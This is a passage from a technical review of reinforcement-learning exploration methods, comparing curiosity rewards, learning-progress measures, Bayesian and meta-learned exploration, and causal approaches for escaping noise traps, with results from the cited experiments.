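Hou and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The variance-subtracting reward fell to zero for both after about 400 training steps, but until then the random digits could yield more reward than the predictable one. Hou and colleagues had developed a competing method, whose reward fell to zero in about 150 steps.

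### Comparing the model with its earlier self

That competing method, learning progress monitoring, estimates how much the model has improved since its last update. It uses a world model and a second network, the error model, which predicts how wrong the world model was before the update. The algorithm has five steps:

1. The agent acts, and the world model predicts the next observation.
2. The algorithm calculates the logarithm of the model's mean squared error and stores it in a queue of recent errors, together with the observation and action that preceded it.
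3. The error model estimates the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the world model would have made in the same situation.
4. The agent receives the estimated old error minus the actual new error as its intrinsic reward. This reward is zero until the queue is full.
5. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm updates both networks.

For the coin, the error model learns to predict a squared error of 0.25, which is also the current model's error, so the reward is zero. If the room's error has halved since the last update, the reward is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Because of the logarithm, the agent gets the same reward when an error falls from 0.01 to 0.005 as when it falls from 1 to 0.5. The reward therefore doesn't depend on how hard a place is to predict, but it also rewards the agent for improving predictions that are already nearly perfect.

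The error model is needed because individual errors vary by chance. Hou and colleagues prove that a reward based on a single earlier version of the model can be negative even when the agent has gained information. Using the expected earlier error prevents this under their assumptions, which include bell-curve noise of a fixed width. They call their reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but they prove only that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. An experience that teaches the agent less could still earn a larger reward.

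Hou and colleagues first tested the method in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. One version had no added noise, another had a wall of flickering pixels, and a third showed the agent a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Across the three versions, agents using learning progress monitoring reached an average of 1,347.6 places, 7.6 percent more than agents using the next best method. The advantage came from the noisy versions, where they reached 1,434 places with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the photographs. In the maze without noise, they came slightly behind agents rewarded for observations unlike those they remembered.

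Their MountainCar experiment shows a clearer drawback. Without the extra action that produces noise, learning progress monitoring covered 76.5 percent of the possible positions and speeds, and four other methods covered more. One of them, which trains several world models and rewards disagreement between them, covered 91.2 percent. With the extra action, learning progress monitoring had the highest average at 67 percent, compared with 61 percent for disagreement and 13.2 percent for variance subtraction. The lead over disagreement is uncertain because each method had only five runs and the results for learning progress monitoring varied widely.

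With task reward added, the method had the best average score in four of six Atari tests, half of which included random photographs. The photographs lowered its score by less than 5 percent in every game. Hou and colleagues also tried Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare. Their agent achieved a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least twice as many.

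### Comparing the model with its future self

Bhaskara and Wang ask how much the model still has to learn about an experience. They begin with a reward similar to compression progress. After each update, the agent receives the total reduction in error over every experience so far. This reward takes too much computation to calculate, but it becomes simpler if the agent doesn't discount future rewards.

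Suppose the model's error on an experience is e₀ when it happens, e₁ after the next update, and so on to eₙ at the end of training. The experience contributes (e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (eₙ₋₁ − eₙ) to the total. All the intermediate errors cancel, leaving e₀ − eₙ. The agent can therefore receive the whole contribution at once, as its present error minus its final error:

reward = present error − error that will remain after training

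This drops the discount factor only to derive the reward. The agent that uses it can have any discount factor.

The final error isn't known yet during training, so the method, called Curiosity-Critic, uses a second network, the critic, to estimate it. After each update to the world model, the critic trains to predict the remaining error from the agent's situation and action. Bhaskara and Wang expected the critic to learn faster than the world model, because predicting how hard a pattern is should be easier than predicting the pattern itself. In their grid, the critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5 percent of the true value after about 400 of the 35,000 steps.

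The critic's mistakes about noise tend to correct themselves. If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the agent earns a reward there and returns. Each return gives the critic another example, and its estimate rises until the reward disappears.

The formula also shows how the rewards from 1991 are related. Setting the final error to zero gives a reward for surprise, which is correct only if the model can eventually predict everything. Replacing the final error with the error after a single update gives a reward for one-step learning progress.

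The table shows each agent's average error on the learnable patterns at the end of the experiment, over five runs. Random network distillation appears twice because it can reward either new positions or new images.

| Source of reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, images | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
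| Random network distillation, positions | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

In the last 5,000 steps, the Curiosity-Critic agent spent 70.9 percent of its time in the learnable half, compared with 42.6 percent for an agent that moved at random. When the researchers gave the agent the true noise level, it spent 95.3 percent of its time there, so errors in the critic's estimate kept it out of the learnable half for about a quarter of the steps. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in this grid, where noise and learnable patterns are neatly separated and the critic can recognise each cell by its position.

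A weakness remains when learning is slow. The critic trains on the error left after each update, and that error is still high if the model has barely begun to learn a difficult pattern. The critic then treats the pattern as noise, and the agent is no longer rewarded for practising it.

Forgetting also remains a possible trap. Learning progress monitoring and Curiosity-Critic both base their reward on the agent's present experience. If the model forgets a room, its error there rises again, and the agent can earn reward again for relearning it.

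*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) rewards an experience according to how strongly it affects the model's parameters that recent training has been changing in a consistent direction, since changes caused by noise tend to cancel out. In a simulated maze of six rooms, an agent with this reward learned to reach the goal, while one rewarded for prediction error on the same features did hardly better than an agent with no curiosity.

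### Predicting progress before it happens

All these methods can score an experience only after the agent has had it, and most only after the model has learned from it. But an agent choosing what to do next has to guess where it will learn. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore defines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect in the future. This is close to the everyday meaning, since people often call something interesting because they think there is more to find out about it.

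An agent could train another network to make this prediction, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber list several obstacles. How interesting an experience is changes as the agent learns, each training example may require a full round of learning, and it is hard to tell which experiences caused an improvement. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask instead whether progress so far indicates how much is still to come.

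They describe learning as a search for shorter programs. Suppose an agent joins a new object to its compressed record of the past and looks for the shortest program that reproduces both. With little computing time, it may find nothing shorter than a program that stores the data verbatim. With more time, it may discover a regularity that allows a shorter program. If the object is random, no amount of time helps. An object is most interesting when something in it makes the agent's past experience easier to describe, or when past experience helps explain something in it.

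Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the probability of a new drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one, so further progress is more likely after a recent drop than after long stagnation. How much progress to expect depends on prior assumptions about the data. An agent that assumes its data came from a computer program, with short programs more likely than long ones, should expect much more progress than an agent whose assumptions depend only on the length of the data. They report that experiments with three simple computing systems confirmed these trends.

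This result gives an agent a reason to leave a noisy television without first working out that the images are random, because a model that hasn't improved for a long time probably won't. But the experiments used simple computing systems, not agents that explore. Blad and colleagues point out that a neural network's performance may stay flat for a long time and then improve abruptly. During the flat period, an agent that judges by recent progress would abandon a problem it was about to solve.

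## The view that long-term task reward makes exploration worthwhile

A child who plays many rounds of hide-and-seek looks in unfamiliar places because knowing where people hide will help her win later rounds. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) uses this example to argue that an agent can learn to explore from task reward alone. The agent may get less reward now by looking somewhere new, but with a long enough horizon it can expect to more than recover the loss by using what it finds.

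An agent that explores only to earn more long-term task reward has no reason to watch a television that shows static, because watching it earns no reward now and doesn't help the agent earn any later. It explores best when it reduces only the uncertainty that keeps it from a higher return, so it would ignore much that an agent rewarded for learning would study. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen, which could learn about the decorations on the wall but wouldn't cook any better as a result.

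The proposal is therefore to drop the bonus. Keeping the bonus for surprise and lengthening the agent's horizon is a different change, because a longer horizon also gives future surprises more weight.

### Beliefs as part of the situation

Theorists call the ideal agent of this kind Bayes-optimal. It updates its beliefs in the same way as an agent rewarded for information gain, but it receives only task reward. It also treats its own beliefs as part of its situation. Standing in front of a closed door is one situation if the agent knows what is behind it and another if it doesn't, and the two can have different values. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the value of being in situation s with beliefs b as:

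V(s, b) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′)]

R(s, a) is the task reward for the action. The sum covers every situation s′ that could come next, and b′ stands for the agent's beliefs after seeing s′. Better beliefs raise the value only if they lead to better choices later, because the equation has no separate reward for learning. An observation that could never change a decision therefore adds no value, however surprising it is.

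### When a trial is worth its cost

Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The agent has never tried a second option, which gives either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, and it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the reward being 1. The second option's expected reward is only 0.4 per step, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward chooses the first option.

However, a single trial settles the question. If the second option pays 1, the agent stays with it and its return is 1/(1−γ). If it pays 0, the agent has lost one step and takes 0.5 from then on, for a return of 0.5γ/(1−γ). Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

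value of trying = (0.4 + 0.3γ)/(1−γ)

value of never trying = 0.5/(1−γ)

Trying is better whenever γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 6.7, compared with 5.0 for the known option.

Suppose instead that the second option pays 1 or 0 by a fresh draw at every step, with the same 0.4 chance of a 1 regardless of earlier results. At γ = 0.9, taking this option forever is worth 4.0, and even a single trial lowers the agent's expected return from 5.0 to 4.9, so the agent is right to avoid it.

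| γ | Known option forever | Fixed unknown option, tried first | Random option forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69.7 | 40 |

An agent rewarded for surprise would do the opposite, because after the first trial only the random option still yields surprise, at an average of 0.97 bits per step.

The Gittins index of an uncertain option is the guaranteed reward per step at which an agent would be indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the option first. For the fixed unknown option, the index is 0.4/(1 − 0.6γ), which is 0.57 at γ = 0.5, 0.87 at γ = 0.9 and 0.985 at γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.99 would therefore give up a guaranteed reward of 0.98 for one step to try the option. The index of the random option is 0.4 at every γ.

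Most options take more than one trial to assess. The index is then the highest value the following ratio can reach under any rule for when to stop trying:

Gittins index = expected discounted reward until stopping / expected discounted time until stopping

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states that an agent choosing between a sure option and an uncertain one should experiment as long as the uncertain option's index exceeds the sure payoff. With several uncertain options, it should take the one with the highest index. Gittins proved that this maximises the expected discounted return if the options are independent and don't change while the agent leaves them alone. *The Gittins Index* (2025) summarises the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

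How much exploration is worthwhile also depends on what the agent believes before it starts. At γ = 0.9, the fixed unknown option is worth trying if the agent believes it has at least a 9 percent chance of giving a reward of 1. At γ = 0.99, a 1 percent chance is enough. If the agent is certain that the option gives no reward, trying it isn't worthwhile at any γ below 1.

### Bayesian planning in practice

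Exact Bayes-optimal plans can rarely be computed outside such small examples, because each possible observation leads to different beliefs and the agent needs a plan for all of them. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) notes that the exact solution is intractable even when the world has only a few situations. It uses an approximation that simulates many possible futures, including what the agent would learn in each one.

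The test used records of 8,124 mushrooms, each described by 22 attributes such as colour and odour. The agent saw one random mushroom at a time and chose whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gave a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gave −15, and ignoring a mushroom gave 0. About 52 percent were edible, so eating at random gave an average reward of about −4.6 per mushroom eaten. An agent that ignored every mushroom would lose nothing, but it would never learn which ones were safe.

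The planning agent had no exploration bonus and a discount factor of 0.97. Even when it started without any examples, its return over 150 steps was positive. It had therefore eaten enough mushrooms to learn from them, and it gained more from what it learned than it lost while learning.

Guez and colleagues compared it with Thompson sampling, which takes less computation. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its beliefs, acts as if that hypothesis were true, and then updates its beliefs. With the same statistical model of mushrooms, this agent earned less reward. They suspect that it was too optimistic, because Thompson sampling doesn't weigh the reward a mistake would lose against what the agent would learn from it.

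### Learning to explore from task reward

An agent can also learn to explore without explicit Bayesian planning. In meta-reinforcement learning, the designer trains the agent on many related tasks and gives it a memory that lasts from one episode to the next, so it learns how to learn new tasks. The memory contains everything a Bayesian agent would use to form its beliefs, so in principle the trained policy can be Bayes-optimal. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* adds that the longer the agent has to collect rewards in a task, the more it gains from exploring.

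Rentschler and Roberts proposed that exploration emerges from task reward under three conditions. The task must recur, so that what the agent learns stays useful, and the agent must remember earlier episodes. Training must also connect an action to rewards in later episodes, which requires a long horizon.

The experiments used two settings for each condition. The first was a bandit, a choice among three slot machines that each paid out with a different fixed probability. The second was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where the agent received a reward only for reaching the goal, and a larger one if it arrived sooner. After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. The agent was a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from the agent's recent history. It had no exploration bonus.

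The table shows how the agent performed when the researchers weakened one condition at a time. A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and 1 matches one that already knows the best actions. Memory is measured in tokens, the units of text the model processes.

| Condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Task lasts 30 episodes on average, memory of 1,024 tokens, nonzero between-episode discount | 0.704 | 0.670 |
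| Task lasts 3 episodes on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| New task after every episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Between-episode discount of 0 | No appreciable reduction | 0.408 |

Without recurrence, the agent did no better than chance in either setting. Too little memory had the same effect, although in the bandit the score fell to chance only when memory was limited to 32 tokens. The agent needed more memory in Frozen Lake because the episodes there were longer. Thompson sampling scored 0.614 in the bandit, less than the trained agent.

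The horizon mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts had expected. With a between-episode discount of 0, the agent had no incentive to gather information that would help only in later episodes. In the bandit, it still tried different machines before settling on one, and its score hardly changed. In Frozen Lake, raising the discount from 0 to a nonzero value improved the score from 0.408 to 0.670, but the agent did considerably better than chance even at 0.

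Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A neural network normally learns to estimate the average reward for an action. They suggest that a transformer, the type of network they used, can instead produce estimates that vary with the details of its history, roughly as if drawn from the range of plausible rewards. An agent that picks the highest estimate then tries various actions at first and settles on one as it gathers evidence. When the researchers repeated the same bandit with different random histories, the agent's choices varied early on and became more consistent later, as this explanation predicts. Estimating the range of rewards over many steps is harder, which may be why a longer horizon helped in Frozen Lake. They acknowledge that the mechanism has no theoretical proof.

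These experiments support the claim that task reward can produce exploration, but they offer little evidence about traps, because neither setting contained a source of useless noise. The score also depends on both how well the agent explores and how well it uses what it finds. In some Frozen Lake trials, the agent never found the goal, and in others it found it early by chance and stopped exploring.

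The training data also made exploration easier to learn. They came from actions chosen uniformly at random, so the agent saw the results of exploring regardless of what its own policy preferred. An agent that gathers its own data can stop exploring before it has learned why exploration is worthwhile.

### When exploring costs reward at first

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that this happens even when an agent is trained to maximize its total reward over a series of episodes. Their simplest test was a bandit in which one arm always gave a reward of 0.5, while the others gave 0 on average but usually included one that gave more than 0.5. Over 100 pulls, the best strategy was to search for that better arm and then stay with it. They trained an agent with RL², a standard method that gives a single policy a memory and rewards it for the total. In four of five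 training runs, the agent learned to pull only the arm that always gave 0.5, for a total reward of 50.

The problem arises because a new agent can't yet use what it discovers. Take the fixed unknown option again, with γ = 0.9, and suppose that after its first choice the agent picks between the two options at random, whatever it has seen. Trying the unknown option first is worth 4.45, and taking the known one first is worth 4.55. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to try the unknown option. As the agent tries it less often, it has fewer chances to learn what to do after a successful trial, so trying the option never becomes worthwhile.

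A longer horizon does little to make exploration worthwhile if the agent often chooses wrongly afterward. Suppose that after a trial the agent makes the right choice on a fixed share of the remaining steps and the wrong one on the rest. At γ = 0.9, the trial is better than staying with the known option only if that share exceeds 62 percent. At γ = 0.99, the share must still exceed 60 percent.

When Norman and Clune lowered the guaranteed reward to 0, so that the agent gave up nothing by exploring, RL² performed well. Similarly, they found that trained agents in a grid of hidden items hardly moved when most items were penalties, but moved consistently when all were rewards.

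In a third test, a maze contained three visible objects, each with a 30 percent chance of giving +1 and otherwise giving −1. The average reward for checking an object was therefore −0.4, but an agent that found a good one could return to it in every later episode. Agents trained with RL² spun in place and never touched an object, as did agents trained with VariBAD, which learns an approximation of Bayesian beliefs. HyperX, which adds a novelty bonus that fades during training, did only slightly better, with an average total of 0.07. Although the bonus encouraged exploration, agents still lost task reward on average when they tried an unknown object.

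Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. One tries to maximise reward in the current episode. The other explores, and its training favours episodes that help the first policy beat its best result so far. Training doesn't penalise the second policy for the reward it gives up, so early losses can't train it to stop exploring. After training, the designer tests how many exploration episodes should come before the first policy takes over. In the bandit, First-Explore earned 127.7 in total, compared with an average of 56.1 for RL² and 123.3 for Thompson sampling. In the maze, it earned 0.47, while perfect play would earn at most 0.64.

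First-Explore still evaluates exploration by task reward, so its success supports the idea that information matters because of how the agent can use it. But it drops the simpler proposal that a single policy can learn to explore by maximising its own long-term return. Norman and Clune also warn that a separate exploration policy that ignores penalties could be dangerous outside a simulation. For example, a robot might damage a kitchen while trying out a recipe.

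Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) had earlier described the underlying circular problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. An agent can judge how useful a piece of information is only if it already knows how to use it, but it can learn to use it only after finding it. Exploration can therefore fail even when the agent sacrifices nothing by exploring. In a simple example, they proved that separating learning to find information from learning to use it could reduce the experience needed by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

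The DREAM method first trains an agent to do each task while giving it a label that identifies the task. This shows which facts about a task matter. The method then restores an intrinsic reward, which a separate explorer receives only for gaining information about those facts.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM in a grid with coloured buses, which led close to possible goals, and grey buses, which never helped. The destinations changed from one task to the next, so riding either kind of bus taught the agent something. The DREAM agent tried all the coloured buses and ignored the grey ones. Two methods trained on task reward alone ended with the same return as an agent that didn't explore at all. The grey buses resemble the decorations in the robot chef's kitchen more than a noisy television, because an agent could learn where they went.

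Task reward alone has also given mixed results with language-model agents. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave these agents a separate exploration stage before each task. Agents trained only on task reward gained little from the exploration stage in most cases, and some did worse. Agents whose training also rewarded exploration gained in all three test environments.

The discount factor (γ) affects how much these agents explore. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents on series of attempts at the same task and found that valuing later attempts more highly encouraged exploration. The best value differed between environments. Minesweeper, where early moves reveal where the mines are, benefited from a relatively high γ of about 0.9, but higher values didn't always improve the success rate. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), which explicitly encouraged exploration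 during training, agents took more steps before deciding as γ rose from 0.5 to 1.0. The paper used 0.9 to avoid redundant exploration.

### What the value function must already have learned

Noise never gives task reward, but the agent has also received none from a corridor it hasn't yet followed. If the value function estimates both at zero, the agent has no reason to prefer the corridor, whatever the value of γ. Agents without a curiosity bonus faced the same sparse-reward problem in the nine-room maze.

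The value function can steer the agent away from a trap only if it already assigns a higher value to leaving than to staying. If the agent has reached the goal before, the goal's value can spread back along the path that led there. In an unfamiliar maze, the higher value for leaving has to come from experience with similar mazes, in which new corridors often led to goals. This is why Rentschler and Roberts's agent needed tasks that recur. A Bayesian agent needs a similar expectation in its initial beliefs, since otherwise it would give a new corridor no chance of leading to reward.

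The estimate also depends on the agent's own skill, and it will be too low for an unexplored room if the current policy couldn't use what is inside. If the agent also receives a bonus for surprise, the expected task reward must outweigh the bonus the agent would give up by leaving.

Norman and Clune suggest teaching these expectations through a series of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. An agent would first explore at random and learn to use whatever it found. It could then learn which kinds of exploration had been useful, and repeat the cycle on harder tasks. They think this might eventually produce general habits of exploration, including something like curiosity. These habits would depend on the training tasks. If unfamiliar things had usually been useful in training, the agent might also approach a noisy television. It would need some experience of useless noise to learn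 when to leave.

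## The view that the agent needs a causal model

An agent might not need much experience of useless noise if it understood how the noise arises. Pressing a button on a remote control changes the channel, but nothing about the press determines which channel appears. An agent that knows this can learn nothing from further presses. The next picture may still surprise it, but won't change its causal model.

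On this view, agents get stuck because their world models represent only which events tend to follow which. Such a model can't distinguish opening a door onto an unexplored room from pressing a button that brings up a random picture, since each action leads to an image the model failed to predict. A causal model would separate the part of an outcome that the situation and the action determine from the part they don't. The agent could then explore where its predictions of the first part are wrong and ignore the second. This would work even for surprises the agent produces itself, which simpler filters tend to miss.

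Researchers have built parts of this idea into curious agents in several ways, but not all of the models are strictly causal.

### Keeping what the agent can affect

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* describes an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be in the next image, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps watching. The paper calls this an "artificial curiosity trap". It argues that an agent should be curious about things it can control and things that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but not about the leaves, which it can't control and which don't affect it.

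The paper's inverse-dynamics method tries to achieve this by changing what the agent has to predict:

1. An encoder network converts each image into a list of 288 numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model looks at the features of two consecutive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its mistakes train both the inverse model and the encoder.
3. A forward model uses the current features and the action to predict the next features.
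4. The agent receives the forward model's squared error, multiplied by a constant, as its intrinsic reward.

As with static on a distant screen, training doesn't require the encoder to keep information about the leaves' movement. If the features leave it out, the forward model doesn't have to predict it, and the agent gets no reward for watching the leaves.

The researchers tested this in a nine-room maze in the video game Doom, where the agent started at least 270 steps from the only reward. They replaced 40 percent of each image with white noise. Agents with inverse-dynamics features still usually learned to reach the goal, while agents that predicted raw pixels struggled, although they had solved the maze without the noise. Without the noise, the inverse-dynamics agents also did better than agents rewarded for an approximation of information gain, which reached the goal 46 percent of the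 time on average. That comparison is less certain because the two kinds of agent used different learning algorithms.

The agent's actions didn't affect the white noise in this test, just as they don't affect the leaves. But the encoder may keep noise that the agent triggers, such as the picture that appears after it changes the channel. If it does, the forward model can't predict that picture, so the agent gets a reward every time it changes the channel.

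The filter can also remove things that matter. A car approaching from the side doesn't reveal which way the agent turned, so the encoder may ignore it, although the method was meant to make the agent curious about such things. Burda and colleagues warn that the features may leave out important parts of the environment that the agent can't immediately affect. The encoder could also ignore a switch that opens a door ten steps later, because the inverse model compares only consecutive images.

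Inverse-dynamics features are only loosely causal. A change that regularly accompanies an action is often its effect, but the inverse model can also use clues about why the agent acted. If an agent always fires when a monster appears, the monster in the first image helps the model infer that the agent fired, even though firing didn't make the monster appear. The features can therefore mix the causes of the agent's actions with their effects. They also don't separate the predictable part of an effect from the random part, as the agent with the remote control would need them to.

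### Measuring novelty in steps

A new channel is only one step away from the old one, however unexpected it is. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, use this fact to define novelty. An observation counts as new only if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from the observations it remembers.

The agent starts each episode with an empty memory that can hold the features of up to 200 observations. A classifier network predicts whether the agent could get from one observation to another within a fixed number of actions (five in the main experiments). The network learns from pairs of observations in sequences the agent has recorded. Pairs within the limit are examples of "near", and pairs much further apart are examples of "far". Pairs in between are left out to keep the two groups distinct.

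At every step, the algorithm compares the current observation with each one in memory. The classifier gives a score close to 1 for pairs it judges near and close to 0 for pairs it judges far apart. The algorithm takes the 90th percentile of these scores, C, because the highest score would be too sensitive to a single mistake. The bonus is:

bonus = α × (β − C)

α sets the size of the bonus, and β sets the point at which it turns from negative to positive. The maze experiments used α = 0.03 and β = 0.5. If the agent is somewhere familiar and C is 0.9, the bonus is −0.012. If it reaches an unfamiliar room and C is 0.1, the bonus is +0.012. The agent adds an observation to memory only if its bonus is positive. Without this rule, each observation would be one step away from the last one in memory, and nothing would ever count as new.

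If the classifier has learned that one press connects any two channels, C stays high while the agent switches between them. The agent then gets no positive bonus for pressing the button, even though it can't predict the next picture.

Savinov and colleagues trained agents on hundreds of randomly generated mazes and tested them on hundreds of others. Each time an agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and restarted at a random place. Other tests gave no task reward and scored the agent by how many map cells it visited. The surprise-based agent used inverse-dynamics features.

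| Test | No bonus | Surprise | Reachability | Reachability, classifier retrained along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, start can be near the goal | 27.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 41.6 |
| Points, start never in the goal's room | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 40.5 |
| Points, maze with doors | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| Coverage, no task reward | 191 | 72 | 475 | 472 |
| Coverage, no task reward, no firing | 217 | 87 | 492 | 457 |

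When the agents started away from the goal, those with the reachability bonus reached it more than twice as often as those rewarded for surprise. Without task reward, the agents with the reachability bonus covered more than six times as much of the map. The surprise-based agents fell into the firing trap described earlier, shooting until they ran out of ammunition. Firing is one of the simulator's standard actions, not something Savinov and colleagues added to trap the agents.

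The surprise-based agents also covered less than half as much of the map as agents with no bonus. Removing the firing action, which let them mark the walls, barely helped. Savinov and colleagues suspected from videos that the agents were staying close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most. So these agents could get stuck even without random events or a way to mark the walls.

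In another test, the researchers covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random images. In one version, a special action switched the image to one of 30 animal pictures. On the easiest maze task, the score fell from 26.2 to 13.1 for agents rewarded for reachability and from 23.8 to 6.9 for agents rewarded for surprise. But it also fell from 27.0 to 8.5 for agents with no bonus, which curiosity can't have trapped. The pictures probably made the task harder for every agent to learn. The test therefore shows that the reachability bonus is still useful when there is noise, but it is weak evidence about which agents the noise trapped.

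The classifier comes closer to a causal model than inverse-dynamics features do, because it learns what the agent can bring about by acting. However, its training ignores which observation came first. Jumping off a ledge takes one step and climbing back may take many, but the classifier learns to treat the top and bottom as near each other in both directions. It also doesn't represent why one place leads to another, so what it learns may not transfer to a different environment. When the researchers trained it in mazes with doors and used it in mazes without them, coverage fell from 475 to 376. When they trained it in a single room, coverage fell to 43, well below that of an agent with no bonus.

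The bonus doesn't measure learning either. The memory is emptied after each episode, so the agent can earn the same bonus every time in a maze it knows perfectly.

### Explaining an outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues use a causal model explicitly. A structural causal model describes each event as the result of a fixed rule applied to its causes, some of which may be hidden. For an agent, the rule is:

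next observation = f(current observation, action, Z)

Z stands for everything chance contributes to the outcome, so once Z is known, the outcome is certain. Any random environment can be described this way, with Z independent of the agent's situation and action.

Suppose an agent calls heads on a hidden coin toss and then learns that it has lost. It couldn't have predicted the loss, but if it knows the rules, it can infer that the coin landed tails, which fully explains the loss. The agent therefore has nothing to learn from another bet. An agent that didn't know the rules couldn't draw this inference, and further bets might help it learn them. Jarrett and colleagues therefore reward the agent for what its model can't explain after the fact, instead of what it couldn't predict beforehand.

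The agent never observes Z, so it has to learn a substitute, called the hindsight variable. A generator network produces this variable from the situation, the action and the outcome. A second network, the reconstructor, learns to reproduce the outcome from the situation, the action and this variable.

The generator could defeat the purpose by copying the whole outcome into the hindsight variable. The reconstructor would then be right every time without having learned anything, and the agent would have no reason to explore. To prevent this, the method requires the hindsight variable to be independent of the situation and the action. A third network, called the critic, looks for violations by trying to pick out the variable that belongs to a given situation and action from a set of others. If the critic can do this, the variable contains information that the agent could have known beforehand.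 The reward combines both kinds of failure:

reward = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + information leaked

λ is a weight, which Jarrett and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments. The generator and the reconstructor learn to make this total smaller, while the policy looks for situations that make it larger.

To see why both terms are needed, suppose an agent has two buttons. The left button tosses a fair coin onto a red tray, and the right button tosses one onto a blue tray. The agent can learn to predict the tray's colour because it depends on the button, but the side the coin lands on is random. If colour and side are each recorded as 0 or 1, each one the model can't predict adds 0.25 to the squared error, as with the coin in earlier examples. The table gives the total with λ = 1.

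| Hindsight variable contains | Model has learned the colours | Reconstruction error | Information leaked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Side of the coin | No | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Side of the coin | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side and colour | Either | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An empty hindsight variable gives the ordinary reward for surprise, which stays at 0.25 however long the agent tosses coins. If the variable contains only the side of the coin, the agent gets a reward only until it has learned the colours. Copying the colour as well removes the reconstruction error, but it reveals which button the agent pressed. If the agent presses both buttons equally often, this leaks ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. Training therefore pushes the generator to keep the side and drop the colour.

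Jarrett and colleagues prove that if λ is small enough, the reward is at least as large as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The reward falls to zero once the networks have learned perfectly, if they can represent the true process. In practice, the critic measures leaks only approximately.

They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a strong curiosity algorithm that rewards errors in predicting features it learns itself. In a small maze without task reward, the agent could see only its immediate surroundings and had to get past four moving blocks. Both versions explored the whole maze when there was no noise. When the blocks moved randomly, the original agent rarely got beyond the first two, while the hindsight agent still explored everything. In another test, doing nothing covered the view with random pixels, and the original agent did nothing endlessly. Random network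 distillation, which is often resistant to noise, also did much worse, while the hindsight agent did as well as it had without noise.

The method also helped in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a dungeon. The researchers made the game less predictable by occasionally repeating the agent's previous action instead of its new one. With intrinsic reward alone, the original agent stopped making progress almost immediately, while the hindsight agent explored most of the rooms. Without the added randomness, both did equally well, so the extra networks hadn't reduced performance. The hindsight agent also did better in a large majority of ten difficult Atari games, though with only one run per game.

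The results in Bank Heist are harder to interpret. The hindsight agent scored far more points than the original, and Jarrett and colleagues treated the score as a measure of exploration. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that a trapped agent can outscore one that explores in this game, so the higher score alone doesn't show that the hindsight agent escaped the trap.

Of these methods, curiosity in hindsight has the best claim to be called causal, but the model it learns may not be the true one. In the betting game, the hindsight variable could record which side the coin landed on, or it could record "luck", meaning whether the agent won. With a fair coin, luck is independent of the agent's call, and it explains every result. If the agent called heads and lost, the coin model implies that tails would have won, while the luck model implies that tails would have lost too. Jarrett and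 colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee correct answers about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The method doesn't need those answers, because the reward depends only on explaining what actually happened.

### Empowerment and causal learning

Another proposal is to reward an agent for having control. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action can tell it about what will happen:

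empowerment = maximum of [entropy of the outcome − entropy of the outcome once the action is known]

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Empowerment is high only if the agent can produce many different outcomes and each action reliably produces the one it should. A light switch and a dimmer dial show how this differs from surprise:

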